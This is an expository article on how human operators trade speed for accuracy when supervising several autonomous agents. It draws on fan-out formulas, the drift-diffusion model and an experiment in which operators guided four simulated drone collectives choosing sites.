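# Speed and accuracy in human supervision of multiple autonomous agents

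## What does it mean to trade speed for accuracy when supervising many agents?

In a speed–accuracy trade-off, people take longer to make more correct decisions, or give up some accuracy to decide sooner. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly by having one person make one small choice at a time. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, dates the first demonstration with choices to 1911, when an experimenter asked people which of two lines of slightly different length was longer and found that accuracy varied with the time they took to answer. The problem changes when one person supervises several autonomous machines, because that person has to divide the available time among several decisions.

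Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which a human operator interacts with a computer only intermittently, receiving feedback from the task the computer runs and sending commands back. For example, a drone flies its own route while the operator watches, steps in if something looks wrong or the drone needs a decision, then moves on to the next drone. The same division of work now appears in software. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes people who run many software agents as supervisors more than commanders, and treats their attention as the scarce resource.

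### Why one slow decision delays the others

Suppose one operator supervises four groups of drones, each looking for the best site in its own part of a city, and all four need a decision at the same moment. If the operator spends one minute on each group, the first gets help at once and the others wait one, two and three minutes, for a total of six. If the first group's options look about equally good and the operator spends an extra minute on them, the other three groups each wait a minute longer, and the total rises to nine. An extra minute on the last group would have delayed no other group. The total delay caused by a more careful decision therefore depends on how many groups are still waiting.

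The effect of a delay on a waiting group depends on how much the group can do without the operator. Drones that hover until an order arrives lose time and battery. A group that can decide for itself may have flown to a poor site before the operator gets back to it, in which case the extra minute spent on the first choice has led to a wrong decision elsewhere. The American Patriot air-defence system is an extreme case. In its automatic mode, according to Cummings and colleagues, operators have about 15 seconds to veto a launch that the computer has chosen.

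The queue forms because people can solve only one complex problem at a time, however quickly they switch between problems. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built this limit into an existing formula for fan-out, the largest number of vehicles that one person can handle. The formula needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle performs acceptably with nobody attending to it, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Cummings and Mitchell added a third, the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention (WT):

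$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each vehicle runs well for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can supervise at most ten vehicles, assuming no vehicle ever waits. With three minutes of waiting in each cycle, the maximum falls to 3.25. Using a simulation where one operator supervised four drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that counting waiting time lowered predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. They present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a given person could manage.

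Most of that loss came from operators not noticing that a vehicle needed them, rather than from the queue. This is a failure of situation awareness, which is how well a person perceives the current state of things, understands it and can predict what comes next. In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020) had 28 people each supervise four simulated groups of 200 drones. They measured situation awareness by asking the operator a question about once a minute, such as which group would decide next.

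Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes an inverted U, in which bored and overloaded operators both make more errors than those with a moderate workload, so a higher workload is not always worse.

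### What the experiments count as fast, correct and hard

Cody and colleagues called each of their drone groups a collective, meaning a large group of simple robots that reaches a joint decision through local communication. They defined decision time as the time from the start of a collective's decision until the collective has finished moving to the site it chose. This includes the search for sites, the robots' deliberation, the operator's commands and the flight. At the simulated speed of 60 kilometres an hour, a 350-metre move takes about 21 seconds and a 150-metre move about 9, so a farther site adds time even if deliberation takes no longer. A decision can also take longer because the operator was busy with another collective. A long decision time therefore does not necessarily indicate careful thought.

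Selection success is the share of decisions in which the collective moved to the best site available. Each decision scores either one or zero.

In this experiment, the difficulty of a decision depended on distance. For a collective's first decision in each part of a run, the best of four nearby sites was either 150 metres (easy) or 350 metres (hard) from the robots' base. Robots find near sites sooner and can check them more often, so a mediocre site close by can gain support before the robots have done much to evaluate a better one further away. By contrast, laboratory studies of choice usually call a decision hard when the options are difficult to tell apart. Once a collective had moved, the difficulty of its next decision depended on its new location, so an operator's earlier decisions partly determined how hard the later ones were.

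A score of one or zero also does not show how bad a mistake was. Suppose the sites in every decision are worth 100, 97 and 70 points. One operator takes the 97-point site in every fourth decision and the best site otherwise, for a selection success of 75 per cent and an average value of 99.25. Another takes the 70-point site once in ten decisions and the best site otherwise, which gives a higher selection success, 90 per cent, but a lower average value, 97.

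*Human collective visualization transparency* (2020) compares a display that shows every robot (the individual-agent display) with one that shows only each collective's summary state (the abstract display). The average value of the chosen site, on a scale from 67 to 100, was 90.3 with the individual-agent display and 92.1 with the abstract display, a difference that was not statistically significant. Selection success was 75 per cent with the individual-agent display and 88.4 per cent with the abstract display, a gap far too large to put down to chance. Average value is the better measure when the second-best site would serve nearly as well. Selection success is better when any wrong answer counts as a failure, as when the question is whether an aircraft is friendly.

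### Three comparisons that look alike

A claim that faster decisions are worse can rest on three quite different comparisons, and published work often slides from one to another.

The most direct comparison is to make the same people decide faster or slower and measure their accuracy. Experimenters do this with instructions, deadlines or payoffs. In one scheme that Heitz describes, a fast correct answer always earned one point. When the experimenter wanted speed, a slow correct answer lost half a point and a fast wrong one lost a tenth. When the experimenter wanted accuracy, the two penalties were swapped. The order of the conditions should be random, because if everyone meets the tight deadline last, they will also have had the most practice by then. If different people work under different deadlines, the deadlines should be assigned at random. Then only the pressure differs systematically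 between the conditions, so the drop in accuracy is the effect of hurrying. The other two comparisons can't measure that effect.

Random assignment matters because people left to themselves balance speed and accuracy differently. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy* argues that neither speed nor accuracy alone reveals a person's ability, because each person also chooses, deliberately or not, how much of one to give up for the other. An operator who decides quickly may be skilled or may just accept less evidence.

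An easier method is to sort decisions made under a single condition into fast and slow, then compare how often each group was right. This can mislead because the experimenter doesn't control decision times. Operators often take longer on hard cases, and hard cases produce more errors whatever the operator does. Slow decisions can therefore be wrong more often than fast ones, even if hurrying would have made each slow decision more likely to be wrong.

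Some economics researchers had taken quick choices as a sign that people favour certain actions by intuition. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) accounted for how strongly people preferred one option to the other and found no evidence in two data sets that either type of choice was systematically faster.

A simulation by Heitz shows how much a comparison between deadlines can differ from a comparison of fast and slow responses within one deadline. He generated responses under three deadlines and fixed the accuracy at 50, 70 and 90 per cent, so that shorter deadlines produced more errors by construction. Then he sorted the responses within each deadline by speed. Accuracy rose with time, stayed flat or fell, depending only on whether he had made the errors faster than the correct answers, equally fast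 or slower. Real data can show the same discrepancy. van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen (2018), in *Fast and slow errors*, note that people told to favour speed typically make more errors, yet those errors are spread evenly over their fast and slow responses. Someone who compared responses only within the speed condition would conclude that time made no difference to accuracy.

Within-condition studies usually report a rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking of decisions by time agrees with their ranking by selection success, on a scale from −1 to +1. The method suits decision times because it does not require them to follow a bell curve. A positive value means that slower decisions succeeded more often, and a negative value means that faster ones did.

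The sign of a correlation between response time and accuracy is easy to read backwards. For hard decisions with the abstract display, *Human collective visualization transparency* reports a correlation of +0.18, which means slower decisions succeeded slightly more often, but its discussion attributes the greater success to faster ones. Even when the sign is read correctly, the correlation doesn't establish cause. *Executive function performance in Chinese youth ice hockey players* reports positive correlations between response time and accuracy on several tests, the largest of them 0.355, and concludes that the athletes showed a speed–accuracy trade-off. They may well have, but the correlations show only that slowness and accuracy went together, not whether hurrying the athletes would have made them less accurate.

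The remaining comparison, by Cody and colleagues, is between whole systems. Each operator used three versions of the software that governs how a collective decides. The original model was the fastest overall and the least accurate. The baseline model, which cannot decide without the operator, was the slowest and the most accurate. The bias-reducing model, designed to give distant sites a fairer chance, was in between on both measures. Nobody had told the operators to hurry with one model and take care with another, so the results may not show operators trading speed for accuracy, even though the pattern looks the same. The models differed mainly in how readily the robots settled for a nearby site and how much they left to the operator. Every operator also used the baseline model last, with the benefit of practice on the other two.

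Comparisons between systems do not always show slower decisions to be more accurate. Decisions made with the abstract display were both faster and more often correct than those made with the individual-agent display. This is not evidence that an operator can hurry without losing accuracy, just as the three models are not evidence that hurrying reduces accuracy. Different people, recruited at different universities, used the two displays, so the display may not explain the whole difference. Such results can help a buyer choose between systems, but they do not show how much accuracy an operator who already has one would gain by spending another thirty seconds on the current decision.

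## Why would extra time help some decisions more than others?

Another thirty seconds will improve a decision only if useful evidence arrives in that time, and it arrives faster for some decisions than for others. The drift-diffusion model, the best-known model of quick choices between two options, turns this idea into formulas for accuracy and decision time. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, trace the model to a method that statisticians devised during the Second World War for deciding when to stop collecting data.

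### How evidence builds up to a decision

Suppose an operator watches video from a drone and has to say whether a vehicle is friendly or hostile. Each moment of video offers a clue, and the clues don't all point the same way. In the model, the operator keeps a running total of the evidence, x, which starts at zero. Clues that favour the right answer push the total up, and clues that favour the wrong answer push it down. Over a very short time dt, the total changes by

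$$dx = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The drift rate μ is the average speed at which evidence builds toward the right answer. It is high when the vehicle is close and clearly marked, and low when the vehicle is distant and blurry. The noise σ sets how widely the evidence scatters around that average, and dW is a random step that is as likely to go up as down.

The operator answers as soon as the total reaches one of two decision thresholds, +a for the right answer or −a for the wrong one. The signs are only for whoever does the calculation, since the operator doesn't know which answer is right. If the thresholds are close to zero, a short run of misleading clues is enough to produce a mistake. Moving them further away makes decisions slower but more accurate, because such a run usually ends before the total reaches the wrong threshold.

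Waiting helps because the useful part of the evidence grows faster than the noise. If we ignore the thresholds, the total after time t averages μt, with a random spread of σ√t. Quadrupling the time therefore quadruples the useful part but only doubles the spread.

### What a higher threshold buys

For this process, Bogacz and colleagues give the probability of a right answer and the mean decision time as

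$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\mu/\sigma^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{\mu}\tanh\!\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Total response time also includes the time a person needs to take in the picture and press a key. The table shows what happens when the operator raises the threshold from 1 to 2, with σ = 1 and time in arbitrary units.

| Decision | Accuracy at a = 1 | Accuracy at a = 2 | Extra time | Percentage points gained per time unit |
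|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (μ = 2) | 98.2% | nearly 100% | 0.52 | 3.4 |
| Hard (μ = 0.5) | 73.1% | 88.1% | 2.12 | 7.1 |
| Very hard (μ = 0.1) | 55.0% | 59.9% | 2.95 | 1.7 |

Extra time helps most with moderately difficult decisions. Easy decisions are almost certain to be right without it, and the accuracy of very hard ones stays close to chance even though they get the most extra time.

The result depends on where the operator starts, as a fixed deadline shows. With a deadline T, the operator can't wait for a threshold and simply picks whichever answer is ahead when the time runs out. If both answers were equally likely at the outset, accuracy is then

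$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(y) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below y. An operator who faces half the drift rate needs four times as long for the same accuracy.

| Decision | T = 0.25 | T = 1 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (μ = 2) | 84.1% | 97.7% | nearly 100% |
| Hard (μ = 0.5) | 59.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
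| Very hard (μ = 0.1) | 52.0% | 54.0% | 57.9% |

Cutting the deadline from 4 time units to 1 lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on the hard decision and about 2 on the easy one. Cutting it again, to 0.25, lowers accuracy by nearly 14 points on the easy decision and about 9 on the hard one. So moderate hurry reduces accuracy more on hard decisions, while severe hurry can reduce it more on easy ones, which have more accuracy left to lose. An experiment with only one deadline can't show whether hurrying generally reduces accuracy more on hard or easy decisions.

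In this formula, each extra second adds less accuracy than the one before. If the operator initially leans toward the wrong answer, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve instead. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) uses this shape for operators with a queue of decisions.

An operator who stops at a threshold does better than one who gives every decision the same amount of time. For the hard decision, a threshold of 2 gives 88.1 per cent accuracy in an average of 3.05 time units, compared with 80.9 per cent when the time is fixed at 3.05 units. With a threshold, the operator finishes early when the clues agree and takes longer when they conflict. Bogacz and colleagues draw on a 1948 proof that, when all the decisions are equally hard, no other rule achieves the same accuracy in less time on average.

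### How much accuracy is worth waiting for

As long as the drift rate is positive, a higher threshold always means a more accurate decision, so accuracy alone never gives the operator a reason to stop. The reason comes from the other decisions that the time could serve. Bogacz and colleagues express this through the reward rate, the number of correct decisions per unit of time:

$$\text{reward rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{mean decision time} + D}$$

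D is all the time in each cycle that the person does not spend weighing evidence, such as the pause before the next decision. For each difficulty, exactly one threshold maximises the reward rate.

Suppose D is 10 time units and σ is still 1. At the best threshold for each, the easy decision takes 0.53 units and is right 98.7 per cent of the time. The hard one takes 1.91 units and is right 81.8 per cent of the time. The very hard one takes 0.24 units and is right 52.4 per cent of the time. If the evidence contains no information, the best policy is to guess immediately. Bogacz and colleagues found that, at the best threshold, the longest decisions take about a fifth of D and are wrong about 18 per cent of the time, close to the results for the hard decision here.

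To maximise the reward rate, a busier operator should be less careful. If D falls from 10 units to 2, the best threshold for the hard decision drops from 1.50 to 0.44, and accuracy falls from 82 per cent to 61 per cent. Few people would accept 61 per cent accuracy from someone who can veto a missile launch. Under the reward rate, however, a mistake is no worse than a missed success. Bogacz and colleagues also analyse versions that penalise errors, and the best threshold rises with the penalty. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, the best accuracy for the hard decision with D = 2 rises to 79 per cent, and the decision takes 1.5 time units instead of 0.2. How long an operator should spend on a case therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be, how hard the case is and how soon the next one arrives.

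Most of the evidence suggests that people are too cautious, setting their thresholds above the value that would maximize their reward rate. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, ran three experiments in which students judged which way a cloud of 40 dots was moving when only 4 of the dots moved together. Every group set its threshold too high. The groups came closer to the best value over 20 blocks of trials, though Taylor and colleagues note that tiredness or boredom could also have lowered their thresholds. Students were most overcautious in the experiment that imposed no extra delay after a mistake, where the best strategy was to go faster. However, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, reanalysed earlier data and found that people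 came close to the highest possible reward rate.

Some caution is sensible when the best threshold is unknown. For the hard decision with D = 10, setting the threshold 0.75 too low reduces the reward rate by about 6 per cent, while setting it 0.75 too high reduces it by about 3 per cent. More worryingly for supervision, Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's excess caution grew as the task got harder. An operator who did this would keep other vehicles waiting while making decisions that extra time can barely improve.

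### Why the threshold might fall as time passes

So far we have assumed that the operator knows how hard each decision is. In practice, easy and hard cases often arrive mixed together and look alike at first. The time already spent on a case is then a clue to its difficulty, because if the case were easy, the evidence would probably have reached a threshold by now.

Suppose easy decisions (μ = 2) and very hard ones (μ = 0.1) are equally common. If the total is still zero after one time unit, the odds are about seven to one that the decision is very hard. The best threshold for a very hard decision is low, so the operator should now accept less evidence than at the start. A threshold that starts high and then falls lets the operator decide easy cases accurately without spending too long on the very hard ones.

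*Of monkeys and men* points out that the gain may be modest. With D = 10 in this example, even an operator who knew the difficulty of every decision in advance would have a reward rate only about 2 per cent higher than one who used the best single fixed threshold. A falling threshold can't gain more than that, because it relies on a guess about the difficulty. With D = 2, the maximum gain is about 6 per cent. A falling threshold should therefore help most when operators have another decision waiting.

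An approaching deadline is a separate reason to lower the threshold. If the autonomous system will take a default action in ten seconds, an operator still waiting for strong evidence by then loses the chance to choose.

### Why some errors are fast and others slow

In the model as described so far, wrong and right answers take the same time on average, which is rarely true of people. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) report in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* that errors are mainly faster than correct answers when the task is easy and the instructions stress speed, and mainly slower when the task is hard and the instructions stress accuracy.

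Ratcliff and Rouder found that the same person's errors could be faster than their correct answers on easy decisions and slower on hard ones. They had three people judge whether patches of dots were bright or dark, with instructions that alternated between emphasizing speed and accuracy. When one participant was aiming for accuracy, correct answers about the easiest patches took about 450 milliseconds and errors took 350 to 400. For more ambiguous patches, correct answers took 750 to 850 milliseconds and errors took 900 to 1,000.

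Errors are slower on average than correct answers if the drift rate varies from one decision to the next, even among cases that look the same. Ratcliff and Rouder give an example with two drift rates that occur equally often. At the higher rate, decisions take 400 milliseconds and are right 95 per cent of the time. At the lower rate, they take 600 milliseconds and are right 80 per cent of the time. Within each group, errors take as long as correct answers. But four out of five errors come from the slower group, so the average error takes 560 milliseconds and the average correct answer takes 491.

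Slow decisions in this example are therefore less accurate than fast ones. A falling threshold would produce the same pattern, because late answers would rest on less evidence. In simulations, *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* found that accuracy can decline steadily with response time even when the threshold stays constant and only the drift rate varies. So poor accuracy among an operator's slowest decisions is weak evidence that the operator became impatient.

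Errors become faster than correct answers if the starting point varies between decisions. An operator who has just seen three hostile vehicles may lean toward "hostile" before looking at the fourth. If the drift rate and threshold are both 1, and the operator starts halfway to the right answer in half the decisions and halfway to the wrong answer in the rest, more than nine in ten errors come from decisions that started nearer the wrong answer. Because these errors have less distance to cover, errors take 0.46 time units on average, compared with 0.65 for correct answers. The starting point matters more under pressure for speed, because the threshold is closer and a lean of the same size covers more of the distance to it.

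Variation in drift rate also limits how much extra time can improve accuracy. In some decisions the evidence may, on balance, favour the wrong answer, as when a hostile vehicle carries friendly markings. The drift rate is then negative. If drift rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens in about 16 per cent of decisions. Bogacz and colleagues show that the error rate can never fall below that share, however long people take. In those decisions, more time with the same evidence makes a mistake more likely, so the operator needs a different source of evidence.

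The usual explanation of the speed–accuracy trade-off is probably too simple. It assumes that speed pressure changes only the threshold and difficulty changes only the drift rate. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, tested it with 20 people who each made 5,000 judgments about the tilt of a briefly shown striped patch, at five levels of speed pressure and five levels of difficulty. Their main analysis left out five people who responded too slowly under the greatest pressure. Errors were 38 milliseconds faster than correct answers in the "fast" condition and 51 milliseconds slower in the condition with no time pressure. The simple version of the diffusion model could not reproduce this pattern, and the fit remained imperfect even when every parameter could change between conditions.

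If time pressure lowers the drift rate as well as the threshold, perhaps because a hurried operator looks less carefully, accuracy will fall further than the threshold formula predicts. Applied experiments with deadlines can measure directly how much accuracy falls.

### From laboratory choices to supervision

In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) advise using the model only for two-way choices that people make in a single step, with average response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder suspect that people make much longer decisions in several attempts, starting again, perhaps with different information or a different threshold, when an attempt doesn't give them enough confidence.

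None of these conditions holds when a person supervises robots. An operator may have four sites to compare and several minutes to do it, and may leave the decision halfway through to deal with another group. The operator can also change the evidence, for example by sending robots back to a site for another look, whereas a person in the basic model can only wait for more of the same kind of evidence. Models with a separate running total for each option can handle more than two options, but they don't remove the other difficulties.

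Researchers have nonetheless applied the model well outside the laboratory. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) uses it to design a system in which an operator examines evidence collected by a drone and decides whether something is wrong in the area. The deadline formula gives the expected accuracy for each viewing time, and software uses it to suggest how long the operator should spend. The calculation is reliable only to the extent that such a judgment behaves like a laboratory choice.

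Road traffic provides more direct evidence. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) review 28 publications that apply models of this kind to drivers and pedestrians, and mention others on air-traffic control, maritime surveillance and medical images. As in supervision, the evidence in traffic changes while the person is deciding. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the case for crossing weakens as a car gets closer. Most of the traffic models therefore let the drift rate change from moment to moment.

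In several of the review's comparisons, models in which people accumulate evidence explained response times better than models with a fixed reaction time or models in which people react once a danger signal reaches a set level. But accumulation models did not consistently outperform other kinds of models. Support for falling thresholds is also mixed. In one study of left turns across oncoming traffic, the model reproduced the response times only with a falling threshold, but in a study of overtaking, a falling threshold did not improve the fit.

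These results show that the approach can work outside the laboratory, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 28 publications. Most of the studies that estimated the model's parameters pooled data across participants, which hides differences between people, and most did not test the model on new data. Twenty-three of the publications share at least one author with the review. Bontje and colleagues also left out research on drivers taking back control from an automated car, the traffic task closest to supervision.

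Even if the model held over several minutes, it might not apply to the hard decisions in the experiments with robot collectives, which were hard because of distance. Once the robots have found a distant site, the operator may be able to recognize it as the best one as easily as if it were nearby.

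## What happened when one person supervised four robot collectives?

In the experiment by Cody and colleagues, operators could usually tell which site was best. They correctly answered 87 to 91 per cent of questions testing their understanding of the situation, such as which site a particular collective should choose. They had more difficulty getting 200 robots to choose that site before they settled on a closer one, while three other collectives were also making decisions.

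### The task

The 28 operators came from Vanderbilt University and the surrounding area, and most were between 18 and 30. After a five-minute introduction, they completed a trial of about twenty minutes with each of the three models, practicing for five minutes before each trial. Every trial had two sections, one that began with easy decisions and one with hard ones.

At the start of a section, the four collectives were 600 metres apart, at the corners of a square in a simulated urban area of about two square kilometres. Each collective had four sites around it, 150, 250 or 350 metres away. A site appeared on the operator's map only after a robot had found it and returned to base. Robots measured a site's value with an error of 10 per cent, so the value on the map could fluctuate at first.

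Each collective had to move to the best site in range, then do the same from its new base. Robots could search up to 500 metres from base, so the search areas overlapped and two collectives could choose the same site. The operator was supposed to prevent this. If it happened anyway, the collective that arrived first kept the site and the other went back to its old base, but both counted as having made a decision. A section ended after eight decisions, or after six if ten minutes had passed. The analysis covers each operator's first twelve decisions with each model, or 336 per model.

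The operator had three commands. "Investigate" switched ten uncommitted robots to supporting a chosen site, and the operator could repeat it to add ten more. "Abandon" made the collective ignore a site for the rest of that decision. "Decide" sent the collective to a site, but only if at least 30 per cent of its robots already supported that site. To issue a command, the operator picked it from a menu, selected the collective and the site, and pressed a button. Commands went to a collective's base, so robots out on a flight could not receive them.

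With the original and bias-reducing models, a collective could complete a decision without any of these commands. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reports that a collective committed to a site once 30 per cent of its robots supported it and set off at 50 per cent, after which the operator could no longer change its course. By default, a collective therefore went to the first site that gathered enough support.

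### How the robots choose, and why near sites win

The original model imitates honeybees looking for a new nest. Robots start out uncommitted and fly off to explore. A robot that finds a site returns to base and tries to recruit uncommitted robots to that site. It also inhibits robots that support other sites, which makes them drop those sites and explore again. From time to time, supporters fly back to check their site's value, and are more likely to abandon a poor site than a good one.

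Suppose site i has value v_i, on a scale up to 1, and N_i of the collective's N robots support it. At each opportunity, the probability that an uncommitted robot joins site i, and the probability that a supporter of site i drops it under pressure from the others, are

$$P(\text{recruited to } i) = \frac{v_i N_i}{N} \qquad\qquad P(\text{inhibited}) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{v_j N_j}{N}$$

If 40 of the 200 robots support a site worth 1.0 and another 40 support a site worth 0.7, an uncommitted robot has a 20 per cent chance of joining the better site and a 14 per cent chance of joining the other. A supporter of the better site has a 14 per cent chance of dropping it, compared with 20 per cent for a supporter of the other. The better site takes the lead in supporters, and that lead helps it gain more.

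This works well if all the sites are equally far away. But robots recruit and inhibit only at base, and supporters of a distant site spend more of their time flying. At 60 kilometres an hour, a round trip takes 18 seconds to a site 150 metres away and 42 seconds to one 350 metres away. Counting only flight time, supporters of the near site return seven times for every three times that supporters of the far site do. If the near site is worth 0.7 and the far one 1.0, the near site gets 4.9 units of recruiting, weighted by value, for every 3 that the far site gets.

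The same bias can be useful in other tasks. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (2019) describes robots that must find the shortest path between two places. Robots on the shorter path complete it sooner, so a bias toward the quickest option leads them to the right answer. In site selection, however, the nearest site may be the worst.

Cody (2018), in *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams*, developed an algorithm to counter this bias, and the bias-reducing model in the experiment makes two corrections. The first is a delay. A robot that returns from a near site waits at base before it starts recruiting, to make up for its shorter trip. If τ_i is the round-trip time to its site and τ_max the round-trip time to the farthest possible site, the model's formula gives

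$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{\tau_{\max} - \tau_i}{v_i}$$

If the farthest distance is set to the 500-metre search limit, τ_max is 60 seconds. Supporters of the near site, worth 0.7, then wait 60 seconds on average, while supporters of the far site, worth 1.0, wait 18. A full cycle of flying and waiting takes 78 seconds for the near site and 60 for the far one, so the far site now has the advantage.

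The second correction makes robots try to recruit and inhibit more often when their site is farther away. Supporters of a site at 350 metres do so 2.3 times as often as supporters of one at 150 metres. According to Roundtree and colleagues, the delay made collectives more likely to choose the best site, and the more frequent interactions sped up decisions.

The delay applies even when the near site is the best one. Supporters of a near site worth 1.0 would take 18 seconds to complete a cycle without the delay and 60 seconds with it. The bias-reducing model should therefore be slower on easy decisions, where the correction isn't needed.

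In the baseline model, Cody and colleagues switched off recruitment and inhibition. Robots still found and assessed sites, but the operator had to build support with investigate commands and then issue the decide command. Starting from no support, it takes six investigate commands to reach the 60 robots that a decide command requires.

### Success and time with each model

Cody and colleagues also ran the original and bias-reducing models without an operator, repeating each of 28 simulated trials ten times. The table gives selection success and mean decision time in minutes.

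| Model | Operator | Easy: success | Easy: time | Hard: success | Hard: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 70.5% | 2.18 | 6.8% | 3.20 |
| Bias-reducing | No | 76.7% | 4.17 | 64.0% | 5.77 |
| Original | Yes | 95.3% | 2.10 | 56.3% | 4.22 |
| Bias-reducing | Yes | 94.4% | 3.37 | 81.4% | 4.67 |
| Baseline | Yes | 95.9% | 4.67 | 88.5% | 6.24 |

Without an operator, the original model rarely made the right choice in hard decisions. *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), the refereed version of the paper, describes the bias-reducing model as 57 per cent more accurate in these cases, but the gap is 57 percentage points, and the bias-reducing model succeeded more than nine times as often. In a second set of simulations, reported in *Human collective visualization transparency*, the bias-reducing model performed similarly, succeeding in 77.2 per cent of easy decisions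 and 62.1 per cent of hard ones.

Adding an operator improved success with both models, but the effect on decision time depended on the model. On hard decisions, operators raised success from 7 to 56 per cent with the original model, but the average decision took about a minute longer. With the bias-reducing model, they raised success from 64 to 81 per cent, and the average decision took 66 seconds less. Easy decisions with the bias-reducing model also became faster and more accurate.

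Operators probably managed this because they had information that individual robots lacked. The map showed the estimated value of every site found so far, whereas each robot had information only about its own site and what it picked up from other robots at base. An operator who saw a promising site could send robots to support it at once, without waiting for them to be recruited by other robots. In these cases, the operator's information could improve accuracy without adding time.

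### What the slower models gained

On easy decisions, the slower models were about as accurate as the original. There were 9 wrong choices out of 192 with the original model, 10 out of 180 with the bias-reducing model and 8 out of 197 with the baseline. Yet the bias-reducing model took 76 seconds longer than the original, and the baseline took more than two and a half minutes longer. The original model was already right 95 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement.

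On hard decisions, 63 of 144 choices were wrong with the original model, 29 of 156 with the bias-reducing model, and 16 of 139 with the baseline. The bias-reducing model's success rate was 25 percentage points higher than the original's, and it was only 27 seconds slower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The baseline was 94 seconds slower than the bias-reducing model and its success rate was 7 points higher, but that gain in success was not significant either.

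Most of the extra time the bias-reducing model took was therefore spent on easy decisions, where it brought no benefit. An ideal system would use the original model for easy decisions and the bias-reducing model for hard ones. If half the decisions were easy and half were hard, the success rates and times in the table imply that this system would be right 88 per cent of the time and take 3.4 minutes on average. The bias-reducing model alone would be equally accurate but take 4.0 minutes. But whether a decision is easy or hard depends on where the best site is, which a collective can't determine in advance.

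Which model is best also depends on how serious a mistake is. If half the decisions are easy and half are hard, each collective makes 0.24 correct decisions a minute with the original model, 0.22 with the bias-reducing model and 0.17 with the baseline. The original model is the least accurate of the three but does best on this measure, which is the reward rate with no added delay between decisions. If every wrong decision cancels out a right one, the figures become 0.16, 0.19 and 0.15, and the bias-reducing model does best. The baseline comes last on both measures, but it would come first if mistakes were penalized heavily enough.

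Slow decisions may also be a bigger problem in practice than in the simulation. Cody and colleagues assumed that the drones could fly for at least an hour, but noted that many commercial models last only about 25 minutes. If the drones stayed in the air throughout, an average hard decision with the baseline would use a quarter of a 25-minute battery.

### Was it the extra time that helped?

The large gain on hard decisions seems to reflect the original model's tendency to choose poor sites nearby, rather than simple haste. Without an operator, it took a minute longer over hard decisions than over easy ones and still got 93 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Cody and colleagues report that it quickly chose a poor site nearby even after its robots had found the best one. In the drift-diffusion model, this resembles a negative drift rate, which a higher threshold would not fix.

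The bias-reducing model changes both which site the robots come to favour and how long they take. When operators used the two models on hard decisions, the average times were within half a minute of each other, but success differed by 25 points. So most of the improvement probably came from the correction for distance, even though that correction works partly by making robots wait.

The comparison with the baseline has a different weakness, which is that operators always used the baseline last. Half the operators started with the original model and half with the bias-reducing model, so practice should not favour either of those. But practice could explain some or all of the baseline's 7-point advantage over the bias-reducing model, especially as the hard section always came second within the baseline trial. Practice should also have made operators faster, yet they were still slowest with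 the baseline, so it may slow them more than the table shows. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect.

The significance tests also probably understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 336 decisions with each model as independent. Each operator made twelve of those decisions, often several at once, and one collective's move could take away another's best site. This matters little for the 25-point gap, but it makes the 7-point gap even less certain.

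### What operators did with the time

Operators worked very differently with each model, as their commands show. In the table, an intervention means abandoning a site that at least 10 per cent of the collective already supported. Forecasts are answers to questions about what a collective would do next. Mental demand and time pressure are weighted ratings from the workload questionnaire.

| | Original | Bias-reducing | Baseline |
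|---|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute, for each decision | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Interventions per operator | 4.79 | 2.21 | 5.00 |
| Correct forecasts | 78.6% | 89.9% | 76.8% |
| Mental demand | 22.2 | 23.6 | 16.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.6 | 10.9 | 7.5 |

With four decisions under way, these rates amount to roughly one command every 26 seconds with the original model, every 23 seconds with the bias-reducing model and every 11 seconds with the baseline. Operators spent much of the extra decision time with the baseline on work that the robots did for themselves with the other models. Roundtree and colleagues counted 4.74 investigate commands per decision with the baseline, compared with 1.78 with the bias-reducing model. Operators also issued about one decide command per decision with the baseline, which required it, but only 0.52 with the bias-reducing model, so in roughly half of those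 decisions the collective set off without being told to.

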